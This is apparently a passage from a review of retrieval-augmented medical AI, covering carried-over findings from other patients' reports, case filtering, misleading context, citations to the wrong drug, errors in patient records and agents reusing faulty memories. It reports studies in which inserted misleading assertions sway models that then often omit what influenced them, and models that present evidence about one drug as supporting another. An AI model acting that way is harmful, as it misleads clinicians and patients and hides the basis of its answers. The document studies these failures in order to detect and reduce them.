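Idoko and colleagues write that filters based on embedding similarity "cannot work", but their data don't support so general a claim. Each of the four groups had only 25 studies, so they could have missed a modest relationship, and they tested a single embedding model. They also looked only at the level of the best score, not at the drops between neighbouring scores that Xia and colleagues use. They had designed a module that would use the similarity score to limit how much each report could influence the model, but after this result they say it needs revision before anyone builds it.

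### Filtering by disease

The team then simulated a filter that keeps a report only if its conditions overlap enough with the target's. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index, as ExpRAG does for codes. Suppose the target has fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, and a retrieved report lists fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and a fracture. Of the four distinct conditions, they share one, so the index is 0.25. The filter would keep the report at a threshold of 0.2 but remove it at 0.4. If the target is normal, the filter removes any report that lists a condition, because the index is 0.

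| | Reports kept, of 3 | False findings available | Target's conditions covered | Normal X-rays with no abnormal report left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% | 4 of 28 |
| Most similar report only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% | 13 of 28 |
| Overlap of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% | 28 of 28 |
| Overlap of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% | 28 of 28 |
| No condition that the target lacks | 1.28 | 0.00 | 27% | 28 of 28 |

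The third column shows the average number of conditions that appear in the remaining reports but that the target patient did not have. A limit of 0.2 cut this number by 61% without losing any of the target patient's true conditions. Keeping only the most similar report cut it by 55% but lost almost half of the coverage.

No hospital could use this filter as it stands, because it compares each report with the target's true conditions, which the radiologist has yet to identify. Idoko and colleagues also acknowledge that part of its success is guaranteed, because removing reports that disagree with the correct answer leaves fewer disagreements. They consider the coverage figures more informative, since a filter could easily have removed the useful findings along with the harmful ones.

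Replacing the true conditions with those in LLaVA-1.5's own image-only report reduced coverage to 16%, because the model had missed too many conditions. The model was not given the filtered reports, so the table shows what it could have copied, not what it would have written.

As a next step, they propose a separate classifier trained on chest X-rays. *MARCH* (2026) describes a similar design for CT scans. A classifier estimates how likely each of 18 abnormalities is, and the program retrieves three reports with a similar set of abnormalities. The model then uses these reports to revise a draft. This design doesn't need true labels, but it could reinforce the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly detects a collapsed lung, the search will tend to return reports about collapsed lungs, which look like independent support for the diagnosis.

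A classifier that accurately identifies the target patient's conditions also reduces the need for retrieval. Past reports then mainly add wording and detail, and the details often apply only to the patients they were written about.

Other designs change what the model receives. *AR-RRG* (2026) notes that a whole report covers several parts of the chest and only some may be relevant, so including all of it can introduce false lesions. It describes an earlier system that retrieves short phrases instead. *Making medical vision-language models think causally across modalities with retrieval-augmented cross-modal reasoning* (2026) ranks past reports partly by how well the features of the new image support the reports' findings. This comes closer to checking whether the new patient has those findings, but it depends on reading the image correctly.

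### Whether stronger models do the same

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and was not built for radiology, so the rates that Idoko and colleagues found may not apply to current models. Their 100 test studies came from only 27 patients, and the pool came from 99 patients. X-rays of the same person are not independent, so the rates are less certain than they would be with 100 separate patients.

Medical training does not seem to solve the problem. Xia and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med, a version of the same family trained on medical images, with questions about eye scans. When they replaced each scan with a noisy, unrelated image, the model answered incorrectly. When they then added reports retrieved for the original scan, it answered 55% of these questions correctly despite still having the wrong image, so it must have been relying on the reports. With the correct image, adding reports made the model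 give wrong answers to 43% of the questions it had answered correctly without them.

Further training can reduce this reliance. Xia and colleagues trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one based on the right image over the one that ignored the image. *RULE* (2024) used a similar method on examples where retrieved text had misled the model, and cut its measure of over-reliance by an average of 47.3%.

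More capable models appear to use examples better. For *SMMILE*, Rieff, Varma and colleagues (2025) had 11 medical experts write 111 problems, each with a medical image, a question and at least two worked examples. Picking one of the examples' answers at random was right 27.9% of the time. The version of LLaVA-1.5 that Idoko and colleagues used scored only 18.7%, while GPT-4o rose from 32.6% without examples to 49.9% with them. LLaVA-1.5 is therefore a particularly poor guide to how a strong model would use past cases.

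A single irrelevant example lowered performance by up to 9.5%. The scoring may also have overstated some models' accuracy. When two Qwen models were given examples, a language model judged more than 40% of their answers correct, but clinicians accepted only 31% to 33%. Rieff and colleagues suspect that the judge accepted answers that matched the examples in format and phrasing. A judge with this weakness would be poor at detecting carried-over findings.

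A model can reject a false finding from a past report only if it can tell that the new image doesn't show it. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested newer models, using keyword matching to look for false statements about chest X-rays, and found hallucination rates of 71.1% for GPT-5.1 and 71.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures can't be compared with the 32% for LLaVA-1.5, because the two studies counted errors differently. They do suggest that a strong language model may still not read the image reliably enough to check the retrieved text against it. Nobody has yet run the three-condition test on a leading 2026 model.

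### Text-only records

A model that works from written notes has an advantage because it can compare two patients' records without interpreting an image. Studies of text-only records rarely count carried-over findings, so it is largely unknown whether models make this comparison reliably.

In Ou and colleagues' discharge questions, the model chose drugs from a list based on the target patient's own hospital stay. Its answer could not include a drug that only a past patient took, even if the model relied heavily on that patient's record. The treatment plans in *MED-COPILOT* were free text and could include such a drug, but the developers scored them by how closely the text resembled the doctor's plan. A dangerous word lowers that score no more than a harmless one.

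*MED-COPILOT*'s interface lets doctors read the similar patients' records. It highlights symptoms, diagnoses and other illnesses in yellow or red according to how closely they match the query. The highlighting helps explain why the search chose a case, but a doctor trying to catch a carried-over finding needs to see how the two patients differ.

Some evidence suggests that models confuse patients in text as well. Ou and colleagues saw this with Baichuan-M1, the medical model whose accuracy fell when it received similar cases. Outside medicine, *When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (2026) tested a model that dealt with two clients who had competing goals. The study used 150 decisions in which the model followed the current client's goal when it had only that client's information. When the context also included the other client's information, the model departed from the current client's goal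 in 22% of the 150 decisions and chose what the other client wanted in 11.3%.

Wrong text can also make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 only on questions they could answer correctly without retrieval, so any new errors would come from the retrieved passages. Both models abandoned correct answers more often even when only one of three passages was wrong, and they tended to state the wrong answers more confidently.

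In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), misleading evidence inserted into medical cases lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. But this evidence was part of the target patient's own case, so relying on it was more reasonable than relying on another patient's record would be.

### When retrieved text overrides a correct diagnosis

*Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) describes a system in which retrieved text seems to have displaced correct diagnoses. The text came from medical guidance, not past patients, so the study is only indirect evidence about retrieved cases.

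The team simulated how ten blood measurements might change over time in each of 103 diseases, based on samples from five patients per disease. A classifier identified the disease from the simulated measurements. The program also described these measurements in words and searched 19 short entries on the typical blood patterns of diseases, which the team had compiled from BMJ Best Practice and NICE guidance. GPT-4o-mini received the classifier's three leading diagnoses and the three closest entries, then wrote a diagnosis with alternatives and citations.

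In the 96 cases with usable answers, the classifier was right in 88 (91.7%), but GPT-4o-mini mentioned the true diagnosis in only 69 (71.9%). So in at least 19 cases, the classifier identified the disease but the final answer did not list it, even as an alternative. Feto and colleagues explain that the model sometimes chose a disease that the retrieved entries supported, which they call the main failure they observed.

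The design made such failures likely. There were only 19 entries for 103 diseases, so the search often had no correct entry to find. The prompt also let the model cite only retrieved entries, which may have favoured diseases that had an entry. The simulated changes did not always run in the same direction as in real patients, so the search may have started from a misleading description. Feto and colleagues report no run without retrieval, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o-mini would have dropped some of the correct diagnoses anyway.

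GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how suitable the diagnosis was and how well the retrieved evidence supported the answer. When the classifier was wrong, the average rating for the diagnosis fell from 4.15 to 3.13, but the rating for evidence barely changed (3.60 and 3.63). The classifier was wrong in only eight cases, so the estimates are imprecise. Still, 94 of the 96 answers cited a retrieved entry, so the presence of a citation could hardly have helped a doctor pick out the wrong ones.

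### Real citations to the wrong patient

A citation lets a reader check that a record exists and that it contains the stated finding. When the record is a retrieved case from another patient, both can be true even though the claim about the current patient is false. If a model writes "The patient has a PICC line" and cites the record of an earlier patient who had one, a program that compares the sentence with its source will find the PICC line there and accept the claim. To catch the error, the program would also have to check which patient the record describes.

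*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studied this failure with drugs instead of patients. A doctor asks about one drug, and the model presents real evidence about another as if it applied. Every claim comes from a real document, so the usual tests for hallucinations, faithfulness to the source and correct citations don't detect the error.

Across 13 models, this error occurred in 8% to 87% of answers under the conditions designed to be most misleading. Models with medical training were not safer, and some reached 86.7%. In a system already in use, Caruzzo and colleagues found the error in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, perhaps because less has been written about them and the search returns documents on older drugs.

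When the clinical evidence about specific drugs was removed from the retrieved documents, the models stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug but made up claims instead. Filtering retrieved cases might similarly lead models to replace some borrowed findings with invented ones.

Checking whether the cited evidence was about the right drug worked much better. This check found 98.7% of the errors, and 97% of the answers it flagged were errors. Caruzzo and colleagues write that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check.

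The check would need changes before it could work for past patients. Citing evidence about the wrong drug is usually a mistake, but a retrieved case is meant to be about a different patient. A check that rejected every citation to another patient would also reject sensible uses, such as "two similar patients needed a lower dose". The rule has to depend on the kind of claim. A statement of fact about the target patient needs support from that patient's record, while a past case can support a suggestion if the text makes clear that it describes someone else.

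Even a true, properly attributed statement can mislead. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that systems can be dangerous even when they give patients literally accurate content from real sources. The statement "A similar patient recovered on amoxicillin" may be accurate, but a reader could take it as advice without knowing that the target patient is allergic to penicillin.

For text-only records, a program could at least search the target patient's chart for each stated fact. A new X-ray has no written report to search, because the model is still producing it. An earlier report on the same patient could confirm an old goitre or a missing breast, but someone has to look at the new image to see whether a catheter is still in place.

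## Mistakes in past records and how they spread

A retrieved case can fit the target patient well and still mislead the model if the record is wrong. Suppose a woman goes to hospital with chest pain, and her doctors diagnose a strained muscle and send her home. She actually has a blood clot in her lung, which a different hospital finds a week later. Her record at the first hospital still lists a strained muscle. When another patient arrives there with the same symptoms and the same kind of clot, the search may well return her case, and the model may repeat the wrong diagnosis.

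A record error is a mistake in the source record itself. It differs from copying a correct finding into another patient's report, and from using an accurate case that doesn't fit the target patient. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a set of diagnosis tests for intensive care, illustrates this poor fit with two patients who have very similar profiles, one with bacterial pneumonia and the other with a lupus flare.

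A record describes what doctors did, which isn't always what they should have done. Many studies still count the doctor's decision as the correct answer. If the target patient's doctor made the same mistake as the doctors in the retrieved cases, a model that copies the mistake is scored as correct.

### How records go wrong

The most obvious error in a patient record is a wrong diagnosis. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 347 medical inpatients at five Swiss hospitals and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of them (15%). *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* reports lower rates of 4.0% to 5.3% for a group of emergency conditions.

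The Swiss figure includes delayed diagnoses, so many of the final records may be correct. In one case, doctors first diagnosed a common skin infection, but surgeons operated the next morning for necrotising fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue. Such a patient's discharge summary would normally give the right diagnosis, but a program that retrieved only the admission note would find the wrong one.

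Errors were more common among patients with three or more active conditions (21%) than among the others (9%). Similar cases are supposed to be most useful for the first group.

Copied text is a more frequent source of mistakes. Doctors often write a daily note by copying an earlier one and editing it. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) studied an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon, where copied text grew from 42% to 56% of the notes by residents (doctors in training) between 2017 and 2022. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes with sources such as drug charts and radiology reports, and found at least one error in 149 of them (86%). Most of the 521 errors were omissions, such as an antibiotic the patient was receiving that was left out of the plan. The error rate may be lower in discharge summaries, which most studies of retrieved cases use.

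Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) note in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that a diagnostic error copied from one progress note to the next can end up looking like confirmed history.

The treatment described in a record can be out of date by a few days or many years. According to a copied sentence in one of the Portland notes, a patient's blood oxygen measurement had improved and doctors were stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. But the measurement had since fallen, and the patient was back on the drug. Outdated statements like this made up 58 of the 521 errors. Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted forgetting to update copied text and warned that an old care plan may no longer suit the patient.

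When guidelines change, a treatment that was correct at the time becomes a bad precedent, even though a reviewer then would have found no mistake in the record. How often this happens in case pools seems to be unknown.

Records can also reflect worse care for some groups. Suppose doctors at one hospital have long given too little pain relief to patients with a history of addiction. Each of those records looks normal, and when a new patient has the same history, a search for similar patients returns more of these records. There is little evidence on how common this is. In *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, which is based on interviews and gives no rate, two residents said that copying old notes forward spreads bias and stigma.

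Diagnostic errors are more common in some groups of patients than in others. In the Swiss hospitals, they affected 21% of patients with a psychiatric or cognitive disorder and 11% of other patients. The difference could reflect worse care, or patients with these disorders may find it harder to describe their symptoms.

### Why more cases do not always help

Showing the model several cases protects against mistakes only if the mistakes are unrelated. Suppose that 10% of records contain the wrong diagnosis, that the program retrieves five, and that the model adopts the majority's diagnosis. If each record is wrong independently of the others, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is

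$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx 0.009$$

or 0.9%. Now suppose that all five diagnoses follow one local habit, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, all five cases are wrong, so the risk stays at 10% however many cases the program adds.

Most hospitals are probably somewhere in between. In the middle column below, there is a 5% chance that a habit makes every case wrong, and the remaining mistakes are independent:

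| Cases retrieved | All mistakes independent | Half of the risk shared | One shared habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |

More cases quickly remove the independent part of the risk but leave the shared part untouched.

Searching for similar patients probably makes shared mistakes more likely. The cases usually come from one hospital and often from one department. Patients who resemble someone with misleading symptoms also tend to have misleading symptoms, so different doctors can make the same mistake about all of them. In the Swiss study, doctors considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all in 40 of the 52 patients with errors.

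A shared mistake is also harder to notice, because the retrieved cases all agree. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the model DeepSeek-R1 reasons, offers weak evidence of this. The researchers showed the model sentences labelled as positive or negative in tone and varied how many of the labels were wrong. Its written reasoning was longest when 75% of the labels were wrong and shorter when all of them were. The few correct labels may have made it reason longer about the contradiction. The task wasn't medical, though, and longer reasoning isn't necessarily better.

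### What models do with false information

No one seems to have run the direct test, which would be to put deliberately corrupted records of similar patients in a prompt and count how often the model repeats the mistake.

Zhan and colleagues came closest to testing false outcomes in past records when they shuffled the outcomes among the five similar cancer patients. The number of deaths shown influenced the answer almost as much as it did with the true outcomes, so there was no sign that the model discounted cases whose notes didn't match their outcomes. But shuffling keeps the number of deaths the same, so it doesn't show what would happen if most of the cases had a false outcome.

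Other experiments put the false information in the question or in the target patient's own record, where relying on it is more reasonable. Linzmayer and Elhadad added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. It was either an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare assertion that the answer was correct. This is how often three models chose that wrong answer:

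| | Invented evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The strongest model was the most resistant, but it still accepted about half of the bare assertions. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 percentage points, while one attributed to a patient raised it by only 4. A past diagnosis comes from a doctor, so a model might treat it more like an authority's statement, but it concerns a different patient, which should make it less persuasive.

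In a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4's visible response didn't mention the assertion 87% of the time, so a doctor reading the answer would often not learn what had influenced it.

A smaller and more realistic change to the record has a smaller effect. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) used the records of 300 patients in MIMIC-III. A language model reworded a passage in each record and then, in a second version, added a diagnosis that nobody had made, phrased as a possibility. Another model, Gemma-4-26B, summarized the hospital stay from each version.

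The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. These rates exclude cases where the summary of the unaltered record also mentioned it. When the model repeated the diagnosis, it nearly always still described it as a possibility. Even so, of the seven repeated diagnoses that a clinician judged unsupported, five seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The usual scores for summary quality didn't detect the problem.

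Researchers could test retrieved cases in much the same way. They could change the diagnosis in one, three or all five cases, using either the same false diagnosis or different ones, and compare the model's answers with those it gives when shown the original records.

### Agents that reuse their past work

Better evidence about wrong precedents comes from agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps and can save its work for later. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, that answers clinicians' questions about the MIMIC-III hospital database. The agent writes code to find each answer, so its task is programming rather than judging patients. For each of 2,392 questions, it retrieved four similar past questions and the code it had used for them.

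Every run started with the same 100 records, and the team varied what the agent stored afterwards:

| What the agent stored | Accuracy | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 100 |
| All its work | 13.0% | 2,411 |
| Work that the model considered complete | 31.4% | 1,881 |
| Only correct work | 38.9% | 1,012 |

The agent performed worst when it stored everything, even though this gave it the most precedents. Its accuracy was 13%, so most of what it stored must have been wrong. Hospital records are much more reliable, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to them. The best result also depended on checking each answer immediately against the known correct one, whereas a hospital may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right.

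The agent's new work resembled the past work more closely when the past question was more similar to the new one. A search that finds more similar questions could make a wrong record more harmful, because the model would follow it more closely.

In a study outside medicine, Xiong and colleagues deliberately corrupted the memory of an agent that planned paths for self-driving cars by adding random noise to its stored paths. The agent's performance fell sharply within 500 tasks.

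Two later papers look at agents that save general lessons as well as records of their work. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (October 2026) describe "error reproduction", in which a wrong lesson could return after being deleted. The lesson leads the agent to act wrongly, and the agent stores a log of those actions. If the lesson is then deleted, the agent can infer it again from the log.

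Their remedy is to keep the logs, write new lessons for each task when needed, and discard those lessons afterwards. They tested it with three language models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Its average success rate was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that stored only logs and 49.0% for one that stored only lessons.

The evidence that one faulty lesson leads to another is weaker. Wang and colleagues counted a lesson as suspect if tasks that used it succeeded less often. In most settings, lessons drawn from tasks that used a suspect lesson were more often suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a lesson may have been counted as suspect only because the tasks that used it were harder. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an association and don't report how many lessons it is based on.

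They also ran a small controlled test on 30 tasks. The agent succeeded on 23% without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. With wrong lessons, it completed only about one fewer task than with none, so the larger loss came from not having correct ones.

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (November 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had reliably solved without memory. A language model classified 184 of the failures (52%) as the result of following a stored lesson. In 70 of these the lesson was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task. The first group roughly corresponds to errors in past patient records, and the second to sound past cases that don't fit the current patient.

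The WikiTrace system links each lesson to the log it came from, so that the agent can check the lesson before relying on it. The agent failed on 4.5% of the tasks it could solve without memory when it had these links, and on 6.5% when it had the same lessons without them. Some of these failures are ordinary variation, since an agent without memory failed on 9.7% of those tasks on a second try. Average scores rose from 87.0 to 90.2.

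Such a link helps only if the original record contains evidence of the mistake. In the Swiss study, doctors had ordered a needed test late or not at all for 31 of the 52 patients with errors, and when a test was never run, the record has no result to check.

### When model-assisted notes join the case pool

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.5% of US hospitals already use generative AI in clinical work. A doctor can ask a model about a patient and put its answer in the note. If the hospital adds that note to the case pool, the program may retrieve it for the next patient. One mistake can then appear in several records, each of which looks like a doctor's independent judgment.

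A simple model illustrates what this could do to error rates. All its numbers are invented:

- Without a precedent, the language model is wrong about 10% of patients.
- It follows a retrieved case for 60% of patients and works alone for the other 40%.
- Following a wrong case always gives a wrong answer. Following a sound one gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, because the case doesn't fit.
- The notes from each round become the case pool for the next.

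If a share $e$ of the pool is wrong, the share of wrong notes in the next round is

$$0.4\times 0.10+0.6\,\bigl[e+0.05\,(1-e)\bigr]=0.07+0.57\,e$$

If the pool starts with an error rate $e$ of 10%, the rate rises to 12.7%, 14.2% and 15.1% over the next three rounds. It levels off at about 16.3%, where $e=0.07+0.57e$.

The error rate rises because some sound cases don't fit the new patient. The model makes new mistakes by following them, and later rounds copy those mistakes along with the old ones. If every sound case fitted, copying alone would leave the pool at 10%, because a precedent would be wrong exactly as often as the model working alone.

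With the same numbers, following a precedent leads to fewer errors than working alone only if $e+0.05(1-e)$ is below 10%, which requires fewer than 5.3% of the records in the pool to be wrong. If every record were correct, the model would be wrong about 7% of patients.

Real hospitals differ from this in ways that mostly slow the increase. Old records stay in the pool, many new notes involve no model, and doctors correct some mistakes before signing. Mistakes that doctors and the model both tend to make could make things worse, because doctors are unlikely to correct them.

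Model-written text can also make later notes worse even when it contains no obvious mistake. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added AI-written summaries to the MIMIC-III records until they made up half the text. A language model rated the hospital-stay summaries generated from these records 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a 1-to-5 scale, than those generated after adding the same amount of text from doctors' notes. That difference is only about half the usual variation between two runs, but even a smaller amount of AI-written text made the generated summaries less similar to the doctor's own for all seven models tested. Having a model reword copied notes without changing their content did no harm, so the problem seems to be the content of the added summaries.

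He and colleagues found much more severe damage when they retrained models on model-written text. In one test, each of four generations of models learned only from reports written by the generation before. The vocabulary of the radiology reports shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, and mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. Mixing in real records and filtering for quality largely preserved the variety. This is a warning about an extreme case, because retrieving past cases doesn't retrain the model and no hospital would discard all its original records.

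AI may also reduce some errors in patient records. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that emergency department notes written with AI assistance had less text copied forward from earlier notes. The study didn't measure the notes' accuracy.

### Cleaning up the case pool

A hospital can check records before adding them to the pool. In the illustrative model, suppose reviewers remove half of the wrong records in every round and never remove a correct one. The pool then settles at 5.3% errors, and the language model makes errors on 10% of patients, the same rate as when it is given no past cases.

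Catching more than half may be difficult. The two doctors in the Swiss study at first agreed on an error in only 18 cases, and they settled most of the others in discussion with senior colleagues. Language models are faster but less reliable. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, they struggled most with errors in how doctors managed a patient's care, which often require reasoning across several sentences to detect. GPT-5 also has a high rate of false alarms, so using it as a filter would discard many sound cases. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen their agents' lessons. On the shopping tasks, this raised success from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that stored lessons, but adding the approved lessons to the researchers' own system lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

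Copied text is easier to deal with because Epic, the record system in the Portland study, tracks which characters a doctor typed, which came from a template and which were copied. A program could use this to leave copied passages out of the pool, or to check them against the drug chart first. Much of the copied text is correct, though, so removing all of it would lose useful information.

For wrong diagnoses, the most useful addition to a record is what happened to the patient later. The first hospital could correct the case of the woman with the blood clot if it learned of the second hospital's diagnosis. However, automatic signs of a mistake are imprecise. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions* found a possible earlier error for 9.7% of stroke admissions, but estimated that emergency visits unrelated to the stroke accounted for 4.0 of those 9.7 percentage points. A good outcome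 also doesn't prove that the treatment was right. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that labeling an agent's attempt a success or failure doesn't show which of its many actions caused the outcome.

A hospital can also remove cases that have led to wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues had their database agent delete a record if the agent had retrieved it for at least five questions and answered fewer than 70% of them correctly. Deleting these records, along with those the agent no longer used, raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9% and left only 248 records.

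The method depends on a reliable judge. When the model assessed its own work, deleting records by their results barely helped the database agent, and the score of an agent that detects attacks on computer networks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Most cases in a pool of many thousands of patients would also take a long time to reach five retrievals.

Deleting a case record that contains a mistake doesn't correct the notes a model wrote while relying on it. To find those notes, the hospital needs a log of which cases were in the prompt for each one.

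Old treatments need a different rule, such as excluding cases that predate the latest change in the relevant guideline. Unequal care is harder to correct, because deleting the affected records would leave fewer similar cases for patients like those who received it. The hospital would have to compare their treatment with a guideline, or with what doctors gave other patients in the same condition.
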